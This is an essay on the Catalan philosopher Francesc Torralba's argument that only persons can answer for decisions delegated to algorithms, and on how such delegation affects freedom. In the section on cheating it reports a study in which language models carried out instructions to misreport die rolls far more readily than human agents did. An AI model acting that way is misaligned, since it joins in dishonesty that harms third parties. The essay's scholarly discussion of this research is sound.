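# Francesc Torralba on Responsibility, Freedom and the Delegation of Decisions to Machines

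## Torralba's work on technology and the terms he uses

Francesc Torralba Roselló (Barcelona, 1967) is a Catalan philosopher and theologian who argues that moral decisions, and the responsibility for them, belong to persons. He thinks people may use machines to calculate and inform themselves, but should not let a machine make a choice that somebody has to answer for. If they do, he thinks they also give up some of their freedom.

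Torralba's remark about freedom comes from a webinar in early 2023. According to *Dr. Francesc Torralba reflects on the current challenges of ethics* (2023), a report by La Salle-URL, where he teaches philosophy, more and more artefacts make decisions for people, who thereby give up their capacity for free will. This is the reporter's wording, not a direct quotation. The distinction matters because Torralba's main book on the subject is under copyright, and the freely available sources are largely lecture reports, interviews and publishers' notices. The exceptions are two journal articles, which discuss transhumanism rather than automated decisions.

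### Career and offices

According to the Barcelona publisher Edicions 62's biographical note for *L'ètica algorítmica* (2022), Torralba Roselló is a professor and researcher at Ramon Llull University in Barcelona and a translator of Søren Kierkegaard, the nineteenth-century Danish philosopher of individual choice and faith. He directs the university's Ethos Chair of Applied Ethics and, according to the Royal European Academy of Doctors, the Chair of Christian Thought of the bishopric of Urgell, in the Catalan Pyrenees. He holds five doctorates, in philosophy (1992), theology (1997), pedagogy (2018), art history (2022) and health sciences (2026). The most recent is on the American psychotherapist Rollo May's reception of Kierkegaard. In 2023 he received the Ratzinger Prize from the Vatican foundation named after Joseph Ratzinger, Pope Benedict XVI.

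Technology is one subject of Torralba's work, but not the largest. Many of his hundred or so books concern education, spirituality and the meaning of life, and several recent ones concern grief, after his son died in a mountain accident in 2023. In a May 2026 interview with *El País*, summarised by the Royal European Academy of Doctors, he drew on Kierkegaard, among others, for the idea that life requires decisions and that decisions always bring a certain anguish. The summary connects this remark with grief and hope, not with computers. A reader could relate it to his view of machines, since a machine that sorts applications feels no anguish about them, but that link is an inference.

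He also belongs to the Holy See's Dicastery for Culture and Education, which he compared to a ministry when Martí (2024) interviewed him for a Catalan newspaper. He said that Benedict XVI had appointed him and Francis had renewed the appointment, and that the members meet in assembly once a year and otherwise to discuss particular questions. He had just spent two days there discussing artificial intelligence with a group of ten American mathematicians, physicists and engineers and ten European anthropologists, philosophers and theologians. In January 2025, his dicastery and the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith jointly issued *Antiqua et nova*, a note on artificial intelligence signed by their prefects and secretaries (Vatican, 2025). Torralba's membership makes the note useful context, but not a statement of his own views.

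### Writings and lectures, 2017 to 2026

Torralba came to algorithms through transhumanism, a family of movements that seek to use technology to improve human beings without a fixed natural limit. In *Del transhumanisme al posthumanisme*, Torralba (2017) sorts these movements into currents and examines their underlying idea of the human being. The nineteen-page article, written in Catalan, is freely available in the journal *Ars Brevis*, which dates the issue 2017 although it accepted the article in February 2018.

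In *Escatologia transhumanista*, a sequel published in the next issue, Torralba (2018) rejects the German philosopher Stefan Sorgner's claim that the posthuman resembles Nietzsche's *Übermensch*, the figure who is to surpass man. The posthuman of transhumanist writing would live more than five hundred years, have twice the intellectual capacity of the most capable human being and suffer no psychological pain. Nietzsche's last image of the surpassed man is a fragile, mortal child, and his *Übermensch* is bound to the earth, not produced in a laboratory. The article is mostly a dispute about how to read Nietzsche, but it contains some of Torralba's clearest published statements on what he does and does not object to in technology.

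The programme issued by Grupo San Valero (2022) lists Torralba as one of four speakers for "Un futuro humano" ("A human future"), a series of three evening debates in October 2022. His book *L'ètica algorítmica* ("Algorithmic Ethics") was published on 26 October. It won the Bones Lletres prize for humanistic essays, which the Royal Academy of Good Letters awards together with the book's publisher, Edicions 62. The university repository's record for *L'ètica algorítmica* (2022) lists 189 pages in Catalan and an indefinite embargo on the file. Only the publisher's summary, a few sentences the publisher quotes from Torralba, and the repository's abstract, which repeats the summary word for word, are openly available.

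The 2023 webinar is therefore a more important source than a webinar would normally be. La Salle-URL states that the book rests on six theses and that Torralba went through them. Its report identifies only one claim as a thesis, that the criteria machines use to make decisions can lead to discrimination. The report does not make clear what the other five are or in what order they support one another. It does quote Torralba directly on transparency and ethics committees, so there is good evidence for his demands on those two subjects.

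On 3 July 2024 Torralba addressed a course on Catholic social teaching in Madrid, which Ecclesia had announced for 2 and 3 July. According to the report by the organiser, the Fundación Pablo VI, he argued that thinking is more than calculating. The report's most memorable line, that one cannot ask AI to be just but can ask people to act justly, is easy to misattribute to him but comes from another speaker, the engineer Sara Lumbreras. In January 2025 he gave the keynote at a conference on the ethics of AI, where he called for interdisciplinary commissions, according to Universitat Ramon Llull's *IQS-URL hosts a conference on Ethics and Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

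A second text by Torralba on algorithms, "Hacia una algorética. Cuestiones abiertas" ("Towards an algorethics: open questions"), came out in May 2025. It begins on page 53 and is the third and last chapter of a small Spanish volume by Alsina, Mejía and Torralba, which collects lectures given in 2024 at the Chair of Christian Thought. The publisher's free sample ends long before Torralba's chapter. It contains a prologue by Joan-Enric Vives, archbishop of Urgell, and the beginning of a chapter by Rosa Maria Alsina. Vives writes that people are delegating the capacity to decide to algorithmic systems without knowing the criteria they use, which sounds very similar to what Torralba says in the webinar. Alsina calls AI a tool without intentions or free will. Torralba may well agree with both, but the sample doesn't show what he wrote.

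In 2026 Torralba discussed *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on artificial intelligence, on Catalan television. The Royal European Academy of Doctors reports that he warned that a misguided model of AI could widen inequality and endanger democracy. The latest item is an interview dated 16 October 2026, Filosofía & co.'s *Francesc Torralba* (2026), whose headline quotes him calling technologists the new messiahs. The interviewer wrote its introduction, which is about the small choices that people cede to algorithms.

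### Delegation and the two kinds of autonomy

Torralba objects to artefacts that decide "for people". In English, this phrase can mean either on behalf of people or in their place, and the webinar report does not distinguish the two. The second meaning fits better with his worry about free will, so the definitions below use it. They reconstruct his argument and are not quotations from him.

Delegation means letting a technical system make a choice that a person would otherwise make, rather than using its output as advice. Suppose a woman asks her bank for a loan, and a program estimates from past repayments how likely she is to pay it back. The program is only advising if an employee reads the estimate, looks at her payslips, hears that she has just changed jobs and then says yes or no. But if the bank's website turns her down within seconds and no employee ever sees the application, the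 bank has delegated the decision to the program. The refusal is an algorithmic decision, meaning a decision about a person or a matter that a computer system produces using rules written by programmers or learned from data.

The program may be the same in both cases. Delegation therefore depends on how people use a system, not on how sophisticated it is, and a crude scoring formula can be given as much power to decide as an advanced model. Some cases fall in between. An employee who approves every figure the program gives him, forty times an hour, only formally makes the decision. It seems more accurate to call this delegation, though the definition alone does not settle the matter. It also depends on whether he could have chosen a different figure, and whether he ever does.

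"Autonomy" is a more confusing term because engineers and moral philosophers use it for different things. Technological autonomy is a system's capacity to act without step-by-step human direction. A robot vacuum cleaner has this capacity if it can steer round chairs and return to its charger while its owner is out. Moral autonomy is a person's capacity to choose for reasons they can recognise as their own and to answer for the choice. The owner exercises it when she switches the machine off to avoid waking her downstairs neighbour, who works nights. She can explain why she did it, and if she had let it run, she could apologise.

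Pope Francis made a similar distinction in his speech to the G7 leaders on 14 June 2024 (Vatican, 2024). In the Portuguese version hosted by Opus Dei, he contrasts AI with simple tools such as a knife, whose good use depends only on the person holding it. He says an AI system can adapt to its task and, if designed to, make choices independently of human beings to reach the goal its designers set. Francis calls these choices technical because the system selects among possibilities by fixed criteria or statistical inference, and he reserves the word "decide" for what a human being does in the heart. Torralba, at least in the webinar report, does not use this helpful terminology and speaks freely of machines that make decisions.

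The distinction between the two kinds of autonomy also shows only that we cannot infer whether a system can bear responsibility from the fact that it acts without supervision. Torralba needs a separate argument for the claim that it cannot. If moral autonomy is defined as a capacity of persons, then by definition no vacuum cleaner has it, and neither does a language model unless it turns out to be a person. That definition will not persuade a critic who thinks that some future system could act for reasons and answer for its acts.

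### Algorethics and technological humanism

Algorethics (*algorética* in Spanish), a blend of "algorithm" and "ethics", is ethics applied to the design and use of algorithms. Writers usually credit the word to Paolo Benanti, the Italian Franciscan and theologian of technology whom Navalpotro (2026) interviewed on the risks of AI in *Paolo Benanti*. Benanti put *algoretica* in the subtitle of a book in 2018. Pope Francis adopted the term in a 2020 address to the Pontifical Academy for Life, describing it as a bridge for bringing moral principles into digital technologies in a concrete form, and used it again when he spoke to the G7. It has since entered Spanish-language academic bioethics, including Gamboa-Bernal's (2024) *Algor-ética y una mirada bioética a la inteligencia artificial*, which hyphenates the word.

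Torralba's titles show the same shift, from *ètica algorítmica* in 2022 to *algorética* in 2025. Vives treats the two terms as equivalent in his prologue to the volume by Alsina and colleagues, and there is no obvious reason to think Torralba means something new by the second. The new term does place him more visibly in a discussion that the Vatican has promoted. His demands require no theology, however. In the webinar, he wanted committees to check algorithms against the constitution and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

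Torralba calls the wider outlook technological humanism, which accepts technology but orders it by ethics and the good of persons. The publisher's summary presents the book as rejecting two extremes: technological fetishism, roughly the veneration of technology as good in itself or as the cure for society's ills, and "anti-technological revulsion". According to the summary, Torralba approaches technology from ethics because a human creation must be open to ethical ordering. The webinar report describes the same extremes in almost identical words, evidently taken from the summary, so the publisher is the only source for the claim that the book rejects both.

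The two earlier articles, which Torralba wrote himself, support the claim. Against the fetishists, he objects to the "technophile and technocratic" vision of transhumanism, and a year earlier he had described techno-optimism as a creed in which technology redeems every social ill. The 2026 headline's reference to messiahs draws on the same vocabulary. He objects to people moving their hope of salvation from religion to engineering, a natural complaint for a theologian. Against the technophobes, he counts scientific and technological innovation in the 2018 article, alongside art and philosophy, among the expressions of a human capacity to go beyond what is given. He therefore sees invention as part of being human, and could not consistently reject technology.

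In the passage that the publisher quotes from the book, Torralba Roselló warns that "runaway technology can lead us to the worst of possible worlds", so he does not stand midway between the two camps. He asks citizens for clear criteria and a public debate across disciplines about the society they want, and he names the agora, the public square of ancient Athens, as the place for it. He then calls for a "broad-based" technological humanism. The quotation ends there in an ellipsis and does not include any account of who would direct technology toward the good of persons, or what should happen when engineers, voters and philosophers disagree about that good.

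## Why he holds that only persons can answer for a decision

Torralba comes closest in public to arguing that machines cannot bear responsibility in a lecture he gave in Madrid in July 2024. According to the Fundación Pablo VI, he complained that artificial intelligence has "hijacked" the great concepts that make people human, such as suffering, conscience and spiritual life. He said that human intelligence develops in a body with pain, perceptions and sensations, which affect how people think. A man thinks differently when he is in severe pain, and a woman in love sees life differently from one who is not. Torralba concluded that artificial intelligence can never be similar to human intelligence, because human intelligence feels, while artificial systems calculate from enormous databases.

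The foundation's report contains nothing from him on responsibility or guilt. The lecture provides a premise about intelligence, but a reader has to combine it with his 2023 webinar and add further premises to reach a conclusion about who answers for a decision.

### The argument step by step

1. A person is responsible for a decision only if she understands what she is doing, chooses it freely, can judge it by her conscience, can feel guilt if it was wrong, and can answer for it to the people it affects. (Reconstruction.)
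2. Nobody can understand a decision about other people in this way, or feel guilty about it, without an intelligence that lives in a body and feels. (The lecture covers embodied intelligence. The extension to conscience and guilt is reconstruction.)
3. Machines calculate and do not feel. (The lecture, as reported.)
4. Therefore no machine is responsible for a decision. (Reconstruction.)
5. People make the systems, choose the criteria and act on the results. (In the webinar, as La Salle-URL reports, he demanded to know who made the algorithms and what criteria they followed. The part about acting on results is reconstruction.)
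6. Therefore people are responsible for what the systems decide, and ethics and justice are things to demand of people. (Reconstruction. Sara Lumbreras said something close to the second half at the same course.)

The mention of guilt in step 1 has some indirect support. Filosofía & co.'s introduction to its October 2026 interview with Torralba describes a machine that feels neither anguish nor guilt and never has to carry the weight of what it decides. The interviewer wrote this after talking to Torralba and may be echoing him.

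Step 4 follows from the first three, but step 6 does not follow from steps 4 and 5, which show only that if anyone is responsible, it is a person. Torralba also needs the premise that at least one of the people involved meets the conditions in step 1. That is usually true, but it is not obvious that it always is.

Step 1 also seems too strong. Some people never feel remorse, and a swindler who empties pensioners' savings accounts is still responsible if he feels none. Torralba could reply that guilt is a sign of a working conscience, not a condition of responsibility, and that the swindler understood what he was taking and could have left it alone. This reply is sensible, but it makes responsibility depend less on feeling and more on understanding and freedom, which the reported lecture covers much less.

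Many writers on the question accept something like step 4, according to an essay by Diéguez (2023) in the magazine Letras Libres. They hold that machines cannot answer for their actions because they lack free will and the consciousness to act knowingly, though they may be good at foreseeing consequences. Diéguez adds "at least for the moment", so Torralba's "never" is a much stronger claim.

### The Vatican's version

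The Vatican's note *Antiqua et nova* (2025), issued six months after the lecture, contains much of what the lecture leaves out. It says that only the human being, not the machine, is truly a moral agent, someone who "exercises freedom in his or her decisions and accepts their consequences", and that only a human being can listen to the voice of conscience and follow it. A footnote cites the Catechism of the Catholic Church, which teaches that freedom makes man a moral subject and that a person who acts deliberately is, so to speak, the father of his acts.

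The note and the lecture argue from different premises. The note discusses the body when it compares human and artificial intelligence, but its paragraph on moral agency relies on freedom and conscience. The note therefore supports step 1 better than anything in the lecture report does.

Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which the Holy See Press Office released on 25 May 2026, is a later and weightier text. In *Magnifica Humanitas Encyclical on Human Intelligence*, Lopez quotes a passage in which Leo wants human intelligence, "with its conscience and freedom", to guide technical innovation and to determine its use and limits responsibly. CommBox (2026) quotes Leo as writing that technology takes on the characteristics of those who "devise, finance, regulate, and use it", which adds investors and regulators to the people who may have something to answer for. Torralba's reported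 comments on the encyclical do not discuss conscience or responsibility.

### An applicant whom the system rejects

Suppose Marta, who is forty-six, applies to run a warehouse. She ran one for nine years and then spent three years looking after her mother. The company's screening system scores her 31 out of 100, below the cut-off of 50, and she gets a rejection by email. The system learned to score from ten years of hiring records, in which earlier managers had rejected nearly every application with a gap in employment. Casacuberta includes picking the best candidate for a job among the decisions for which organisations use machine learning. Torralba does not give this example, but his argument can be applied to each of the people involved.

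The designer chose to make the system imitate past decisions when she could have had it predict how well people would do the job, so she answers for that criterion. She may have meant no harm. Alcoberro, in *Ex machina*, a Catalan book on the ethics of algorithms, reminds technophobes that biases do not always come from bad faith. By Torralba's argument, good faith affects how much Marta should blame the designer, but not whether the designer owes her an explanation.

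If the data supplier who sold the hiring records knew that the old managers rejected people with gaps in their work history, and he did not tell the buyer, he is responsible for withholding that information. If he did not know and had no reason to check, he does not meet the condition of understanding and bears little or no responsibility for the rejection.

The vendor told the company that her product was objective. She could have found the problem in an afternoon by testing it with a few hundred pairs of invented CVs, each pair identical except for a three-year gap in one of them. She chose not to, and she is responsible for that choice.

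Torralba's argument is harder to apply to the employer, because a company has no conscience. Under it, responsibility has to fall on the director who bought the system, set the cut-off and decided that nobody would read the applications below it. That last decision matters most, because it made a low score enough for a refusal. The Vatican also wants the law to keep "all legal entities" accountable for their use of AI, so it evidently recognises a kind of accountability that does not need a conscience.

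The manager accepted the list of rejections on a Friday with one click. If she had the time and authority to open Marta's file, she could have seen the nine years of experience in it, and she was the last person who could have said yes. If the director gave her four hundred names and ten minutes, she hardly had a free choice, and he is responsible for that too. In *Automation and Moral Autonomy*, Degli-Esposti likewise stresses the moral responsibility of AI's users as well as its developers.

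The company may say in the email that it is sorry, though nobody is. Marta can complain that the system is unfair, much as a customer complains that a shop's scales are wrong, and the company can have it corrected. But only one of these people can apologize or admit that somebody treated her unjustly.

### When nobody foresaw the harm

Marta's case is easy because somebody could have found the fault. In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) discusses machines that keep learning while in use. People traditionally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person knows what it will do and can control it. Matthias argues that if the machine changes its own rules through experience, nobody has enough control over its behaviour to take the blame. Society can either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that the usual ideas of responsibility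 cannot close.

Suppose the screening system keeps adjusting itself after installation and starts to mark down people who apply late at night, which harms those who work evening shifts. No record contained this rule, and no test would have caught it. The designer, the vendor and the director can each truthfully say that they did not foresee it. Telling an applicant who works evenings that "persons are responsible" is then of little use to her, because she still does not know which person is.

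In its own note, the Vatican concedes that very deep neural networks make it hard to understand how a system reached its result, and therefore hard to determine who is responsible when something goes wrong. Alcoberro makes the related point that once people use a tool, its programmers no longer control it, and it is exposed to habits and beliefs they could not predict.

Torralba has a fairly good reply. The director did not foresee this particular rule, but he is answerable for installing the filter because he knew it would reject people for reasons nobody had checked. The Vatican takes the same view of users, who are "ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated". Torralba could also accept the option that Matthias dismisses and say that a company should not use such a system for hiring at all, since there are other ways to hire.

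The reply works less well when refusing to use the machine would also do harm. A hospital's learning system might find tumours earlier than its radiologists do, but one day miss one in a way nobody has seen before. The hospital was right to use the system, so it is hard to say what anyone there should feel guilty about. The director can agree in advance to take responsibility for all such errors. This may be a good arrangement, but it is more like insuring against errors than feeling guilty about them.

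The more conditions Torralba adds to step 1 to exclude machines, the more often the people around the machine will also fail to meet them. If responsibility required only a role and a duty to repair the damage, there would always be a responsible person, but the definition would no longer explain why that person must have a conscience.

### Moral agents without minds

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue that something can be a moral agent without a mind, consciousness, feelings or free will. They count something as an agent if it interacts with its environment, can change its state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules that govern those changes. Such an agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. The self-adjusting screening system would probably qualify.

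Floridi and Sanders contradict Torralba less than they seem to, because they separate accountability from responsibility. They hold that an artificial agent can be accountable, meaning that it is the source of the harm and people may repair, restrict or delete it. They do not think it deserves blame, which they reserve for responsible agents. Torralba can accept nearly all of this and object only to the word "moral". Floridi's recent position is even closer to Torralba's. Fontevecchia (2026), in the introduction to the interview *Luciano Floridi*, summarises it as the view that AI is agency and not intelligence, since it acts and produces effects without understanding anything.

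Torralba still disagrees with Floridi and Sanders about what to do after a harm. They think it useful to identify an artificial source of evil without always searching for a guilty human being. Torralba would fear that the search will stop too soon, and in a company that has paid for the system, it may well do so. But in the night-shift case, switching the system off on the first day helps applicants more than spending a month finding out whom to blame, and the company can do both.

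In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots a legal status as "electronic persons", which would require them to pay for damage they caused. The Commission did not take up the idea. Torralba's argument does not strictly rule it out, since companies already pay damages without having consciences. He could object that a robot's money would come from its owners, and that its legal status would let them limit what they owe.

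### Whether the argument needs a limit on what machines can do

In *Por una aproximación humanista no reaccionaria a la IA*, Javier Jurado González (2023), of Comillas Pontifical University in Madrid, criticises humanists who defend human uniqueness with whatever argument is available. He compares them with believers who look for God in the gaps of scientific knowledge and have to retreat as the gaps close. He names nobody, out of courtesy, so there is no reason to think he means Torralba. He even lists "technological humanism" among his own keywords.

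Some of the criticism still applies to the Madrid lecture. Jurado thinks it imprudent to make categorical claims about what machines will always lack, because such claims tend to turn out wrong. He is also unimpressed by humanists who treat emotions as something no machine will ever have. He argues that emotions are biological adaptations and that other animals have them. He would prefer to discuss consciousness, and whether a system can interpret an emotion correctly without feeling it. Torralba's remarks on pain and love partly address this, since he claims that experience changes how people think, but he moves very quickly from there to conclusions about what machines will always lack.

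Jurado's point about animals also shows that feeling may be necessary for responsibility but is clearly not enough. A dog has a body, feels pain and becomes attached to people, yet nobody asks it to answer for biting someone. The argument therefore has to depend on conscience, which the lecture report mentions only in a list of concepts that AI has hijacked.

If Torralba's argument rests on conscience, it doesn't depend on any limit to what machines can do. A system could rank applicants more accurately than any manager, explain its ranking and notice its own mistakes, and steps 1 to 6 would be unaffected as long as it had no conscience. In another footnote, the Vatican takes this position on intelligence, holding that a future artificial general intelligence would remain functional in nature even if it seemed truly intelligent.

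Peirats and Arteaga (2026), in *Verdad, prudencia y mediación técnica*, develop a similar view using two terms from Thomas Aquinas. *Consilium* is deliberation, in which a person gathers and compares the options, and they think AI can legitimately do a great deal at this stage. *Imperium* is the command to act, which no one can transfer from the human subject. They set no limit on how good AI's advice may become. This position would be safer for Torralba than the one in the lecture, and to adopt it he would have to give up only the claim that artificial intelligence can never be similar to human intelligence.

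If no behaviour counts as evidence of conscience, however, no behaviour could show that Torralba is wrong. A future system might admit a mistake, try to make up for it and act differently the next time, and he would still have to say that nobody was there to be sorry. He may be right, but he would need a theory of consciousness to show it. Jurado's advice to suspend judgement where necessary seems better than a flat denial.

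Torralba's practical conclusion does not depend on settling this. If the director had given the job to a human recruiter who threw out every application with a gap, the recruiter would be responsible, but the director would still have to answer for choosing him and never checking his work. The same would be true if the screening system had a conscience. Step 6 could still be true even if step 4 were false, because delegating to a moral agent doesn't release the person who delegates from responsibility.

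### Whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them

People may remain responsible and still behave as though they were not. Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, a *Nature* paper reporting thirteen studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people saw a die roll and reported the result. They earned more for reporting higher numbers, so they could profit by lying.

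Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and about 95 per cent of them were honest. Others instructed a machine to report for them. When they wrote exact rules stating which number to report for each roll, about 75 per cent were honest. When they set only a goal, on a scale from maximum accuracy to maximum profit, 12 to 16 per cent were honest. Cheating also rose when participants trained the machine by choosing example data. These effects appeared whether participants had to delegate or could choose.

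The size of the drop depends heavily on how people delegate. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" has to state the lie, while someone who moves a dial towards profit does not. Similarly, Marta's director would probably never write "reject people who have cared for a parent", but he can easily ask a system to find candidates like past hires who did well.

The experiments support Torralba's worry that conscience restrains people less when they act through a machine. They cannot show who is responsible, which is a moral question, and the stakes were a few cents on a die roll, far lower than in a decision about someone's job. In further studies, participants gave written instructions either to other people or to large language models. The participants did not consistently ask the models for more cheating, but the models were far more likely than the people to carry out instructions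 to cheat fully.

A person in the middle of the chain can refuse, and in these studies many did. However, when the researchers explicitly prohibited cheating in that particular task, the models were less likely to comply with requests to cheat, though this usually did not stop them completely. These models are also old by the standards of late 2026. Developers can therefore build at least some refusal into a system without giving it a conscience, and Torralba would have to say that the developers deserve the credit for it.

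## How delegating choices to algorithms affects freedom

Torralba claimed in a 2023 webinar that people are giving away their capacity for free will, according to La Salle-URL's report of the event. The report covers the claim in one sentence and gives no argument for it. Taken literally, the claim is hard to believe. A driver who follows her satellite navigation through Barcelona can still turn left when the screen shows a right turn, so she has as much free will as when she set out, though she isn't using it to choose streets. The claim becomes more plausible if years of such journeys leave her unable to find her own way.

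In his introduction to the October 2026 interview in Filosofía & co., the interviewer, Javier Correa Román, also begins with small choices. He says people long ago began letting the algorithm that knows them best choose their route to work, tonight's series and Saturday's restaurant. He grants that this seems harmless, then asks what happens when people, for the same convenience, start letting algorithms decide whom they hire or love.

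Correa's list runs from trivial choices to important ones, but it also mixes different kinds of delegation. Someone who lets an app choose a restaurant gives up her own choice and lives with the result. When a manager lets a system choose whom to hire, the applicant suffers if the choice is bad. In love, a dating app narrows a man's choice by selecting which people he sees, but he still has to fall in love with one of them himself.

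### What a person could lose

One possible loss is that people make fewer choices. Torralba asserts this loss most clearly, saying that more and more artefacts decide for people. Researchers could check this by counting the decisions people make in a week with and without their devices, but the count would be a poor measure of freedom. A man with a thermostat makes fewer decisions than his grandfather, who had to tend a stove all day, but nobody would call the grandfather freer for that reason.

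A more serious possibility is that people become worse at choosing. The webinar report's use of "capacity" suggests that Torralba means this too, though the word may be the reporter's. To show this, researchers would have to take the device away and find that people chose worse than they did before they had it. The decline would have to last beyond the first day, since most people are clumsy at first without a tool they are used to.

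People's preferences could also change to suit the system. A woman may choose the series she likes every night, even though years of recommendations have taught her to like them. Torralba does not make this claim in the webinar. He comes closest in the 2017 article, where he writes that audiovisual stimuli now shape the human soul, but he is discussing mass media and may only be summarising the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk.

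An experiment could test whether recommendations shape people's tastes by giving randomly chosen groups different recommendations for some months, then letting everyone pick from the same unranked list. If the groups chose differently, the recommendations had shaped their tastes. Friends and teachers also shape tastes, so it would also matter whether people still endorsed a preference after learning where it came from. The political philosopher Daniel Innerarity (2024), in *Defensa y crítica de la gobernanza algorítmica*, describes the danger as a comfortable paternalism that gives people what they want and spares them from thinking about it. Their existing desires then take priority over the desires they would like to have. For example, a viewer might start a fourth episode at one in the morning while wishing she wanted to go to bed.

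### Studies of skill and judgement

Some of the best evidence that reliance on AI can weaken an ability comes from hospitals. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after.

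The drop is worrying because these doctors were experienced. But the study was observational, and the two groups of patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. It also covers only the first few months, and its findings may not apply to decisions such as whom to hire, which are very different from spotting a growth on a screen.

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary judgement by surveying 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The participants gave 936 examples of tasks they had done with it. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while people who were more confident in themselves reported more. These are correlations between self-reports, so they don't show that confidence in the AI reduces critical thinking. Workers may trust the AI most with dull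 tasks that never needed much thought. Participants also said their thinking had shifted towards checking and combining the AI's answers, which still requires judgement.

The Polish study therefore gives some support to Torralba's claim about weakened ability, but only for one skill. Neither study measured whether a system had changed what people wanted, and neither was about moral decisions.

### Convenience and salvation

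Correa argues that people hand choices over to algorithms for convenience, and others share this view. Degli-Esposti (2026), in *Automatización y autonomía moral*, warns against adapting to the logic of automation out of comfort or naivety. Innerarity observes that people demand more self-determination than they are willing to exercise when offered comforts.

The 2017 article offers another explanation, faith in technology as a saviour, although it never discusses algorithms that make decisions. Torralba divides transhumanism into three currents. Liberal transhumanists, led by the American futurist Zoltan Istvan, seek immortality and claim a right to do whatever they like with their own bodies as long as they don't harm others. Torralba thinks they inflate individual freedom at the expense of equality. Social transhumanists, such as James Hughes and the French activist Marc Roux, want everyone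 to have access to the same improvements and expect the state to ensure it. Faith in technology as a saviour is strongest in the third current, the techno-optimists, whose main figure is the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

The second half of the article explains why this appeals to people. Nineteenth-century utopians wanted to change laws, workplaces and governments, and when their projects failed, people no longer had a grand story about the future. Transhumanism provides one, in which humans improve themselves by altering their species. Torralba quotes the philosopher Antonio Diéguez, who calls it a project of secular salvation that requires no immediate sacrifice and little change in how its followers live. Such a faith is convenient, so the two explanations support each other.

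Torralba also finds pessimism at the root of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. Its founder, Norbert Wiener, wrote that human beings are castaways on a doomed planet. If everything tends towards disorder, political effort seems futile and only technical action offers hope. Anyone who believes this has a reason to hand over much more to algorithms than the choice of a restaurant. In 2017 the redeemer was technology, but the 2026 headline gives that role to technologists, who can be questioned about this faith.

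The philosopher Adela Cortina (2019), in *Ética de la inteligencia artificial*, describes a real case that closely fits Torralba's account. In April 2018, two businessmen backed the candidacy of an android called Michihito Matsuda in municipal elections in Tama, on the outskirts of Tokyo. The campaign promised to end corruption, and the android received 4,013 votes. One of the businessmen, Tetsuzo Matsumoto, had claimed in the subtitle of his book *The Day AI Becomes God* that the singularity will save humanity.

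Faith in technology probably explains the ambitions of some people who build decision-making algorithms better than it explains the habits of those who use them. Few people who let a phone choose their route have such faith; they want to get to work on time. Torralba himself says that the transhumanist currents share a search for technical improvement that respects personal autonomy, so many transhumanists would be surprised to hear that they were giving their freedom away.

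Torralba also says that a weariness of being oneself dominates posthumanist thought. He doesn't connect this weariness with algorithms, but it might better explain why people delegate choices to them. Choosing is tiring, and a person may want to be rid of it even when she has plenty of time. Innerarity quotes the historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison as saying that machines would offer freedom from the will in place of freedom of the will.

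### Delegating on purpose

Suppose a nurse lets an app plan her family's meals and order the shopping because she would like to spend the hour this saves playing the cello. She has replaced forty decisions with one, which she made for reasons she recognises as her own. That is an exercise of moral autonomy, so it would be odd to say she had given away her free will.

Torralba could accept this and still object to most delegation, because most of it does not happen this way. Few people decided that a company should choose the order in which they see their friends' news. The setting was already on when they opened the app. He could add that the nurse remains free only while she can cancel the service and still plan a meal herself. Both replies are reasonable, but they narrow his claim to delegation that people never noticed or can no longer undo. I think the narrower claim is better than the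 one in the webinar report.

### A machine that asks questions

The idea that AI might make people better at moral choice runs through the last part of *Más (que) humanos*, a 2021 collection on human enhancement edited by Francisco Lara and Julian Savulescu. Torralba's 2017 article lists Savulescu among the leading figures of social transhumanism. The best-known proposal in the book is by Lara and Jan Deckers. Rueda's *¿Automatizando la mejora moral humana?* (2023) contrasts it with earlier models by Savulescu and others, which gave users a secondary role in their own improvement.

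In those earlier models, a user tells the system her values and it advises her which action fits them. Lara and Deckers want a chatbot that questions her as Socrates questioned the Athenians. If she says that she ought to put her father in a care home, it might ask what she knows about the home, what she means by "ought", and whether she would say the same if her brother had the spare room instead. It would also point out gaps in her reasoning and make her aware of her limitations. *AI Moral Enhancement* quotes their aim as helping a person "to learn to reason ethically", rather than to learn which actions the system approves. Lara later expanded the design in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* and named it SocrAI.

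This arrangement involves no delegation, since the woman makes the decision about her father herself. Torralba has little reason to oppose it and might even like it, since he has translated Kierkegaard, who wrote his dissertation on Socratic irony. The proposal shows that people can use more AI without making fewer choices themselves.

Another contributor to the book, Aníbal Monasterio-Astobiza, warns of "moral atrophy", in which habitual use of artificial assistants damages people's moral skills over time. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* similarly objects that systems that deliver finished judgements remove chances to practise moral reasoning. *Limitations of Computational Morality* cites the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who thinks people can more easily use AI to act as if they were more intelligent than to become more intelligent. The Socratic design answers these worries better than its rivals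 do, but only while people tolerate its questions. Today's chatbots can already hold such a conversation, but they will also give a direct answer to anyone who asks for one.

### When keeping the choice harms someone else

In the cases so far, the person who delegates a decision is also the one who gains or loses by it, but in a hospital the consequences fall on patients. Suppose a committee has one kidney and six patients, and a system predicts better than the doctors how many years each patient would gain from it. If the doctors ignore the prediction to preserve their own judgement through practice, a patient may lose several years of life.

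Rueda points out that the aim is often a more ethical decision, whether or not it improves the people who make it, as in the allocation of scarce medical resources. He also warns that AI can be biased and make mistakes, so doctors shouldn't accept every prediction. But Torralba's claim is about what the decider loses, and it does little to address the patient's concerns. Innerarity likewise reminds humanists that people invented standardised procedures partly to protect each other from arbitrary human decisions.

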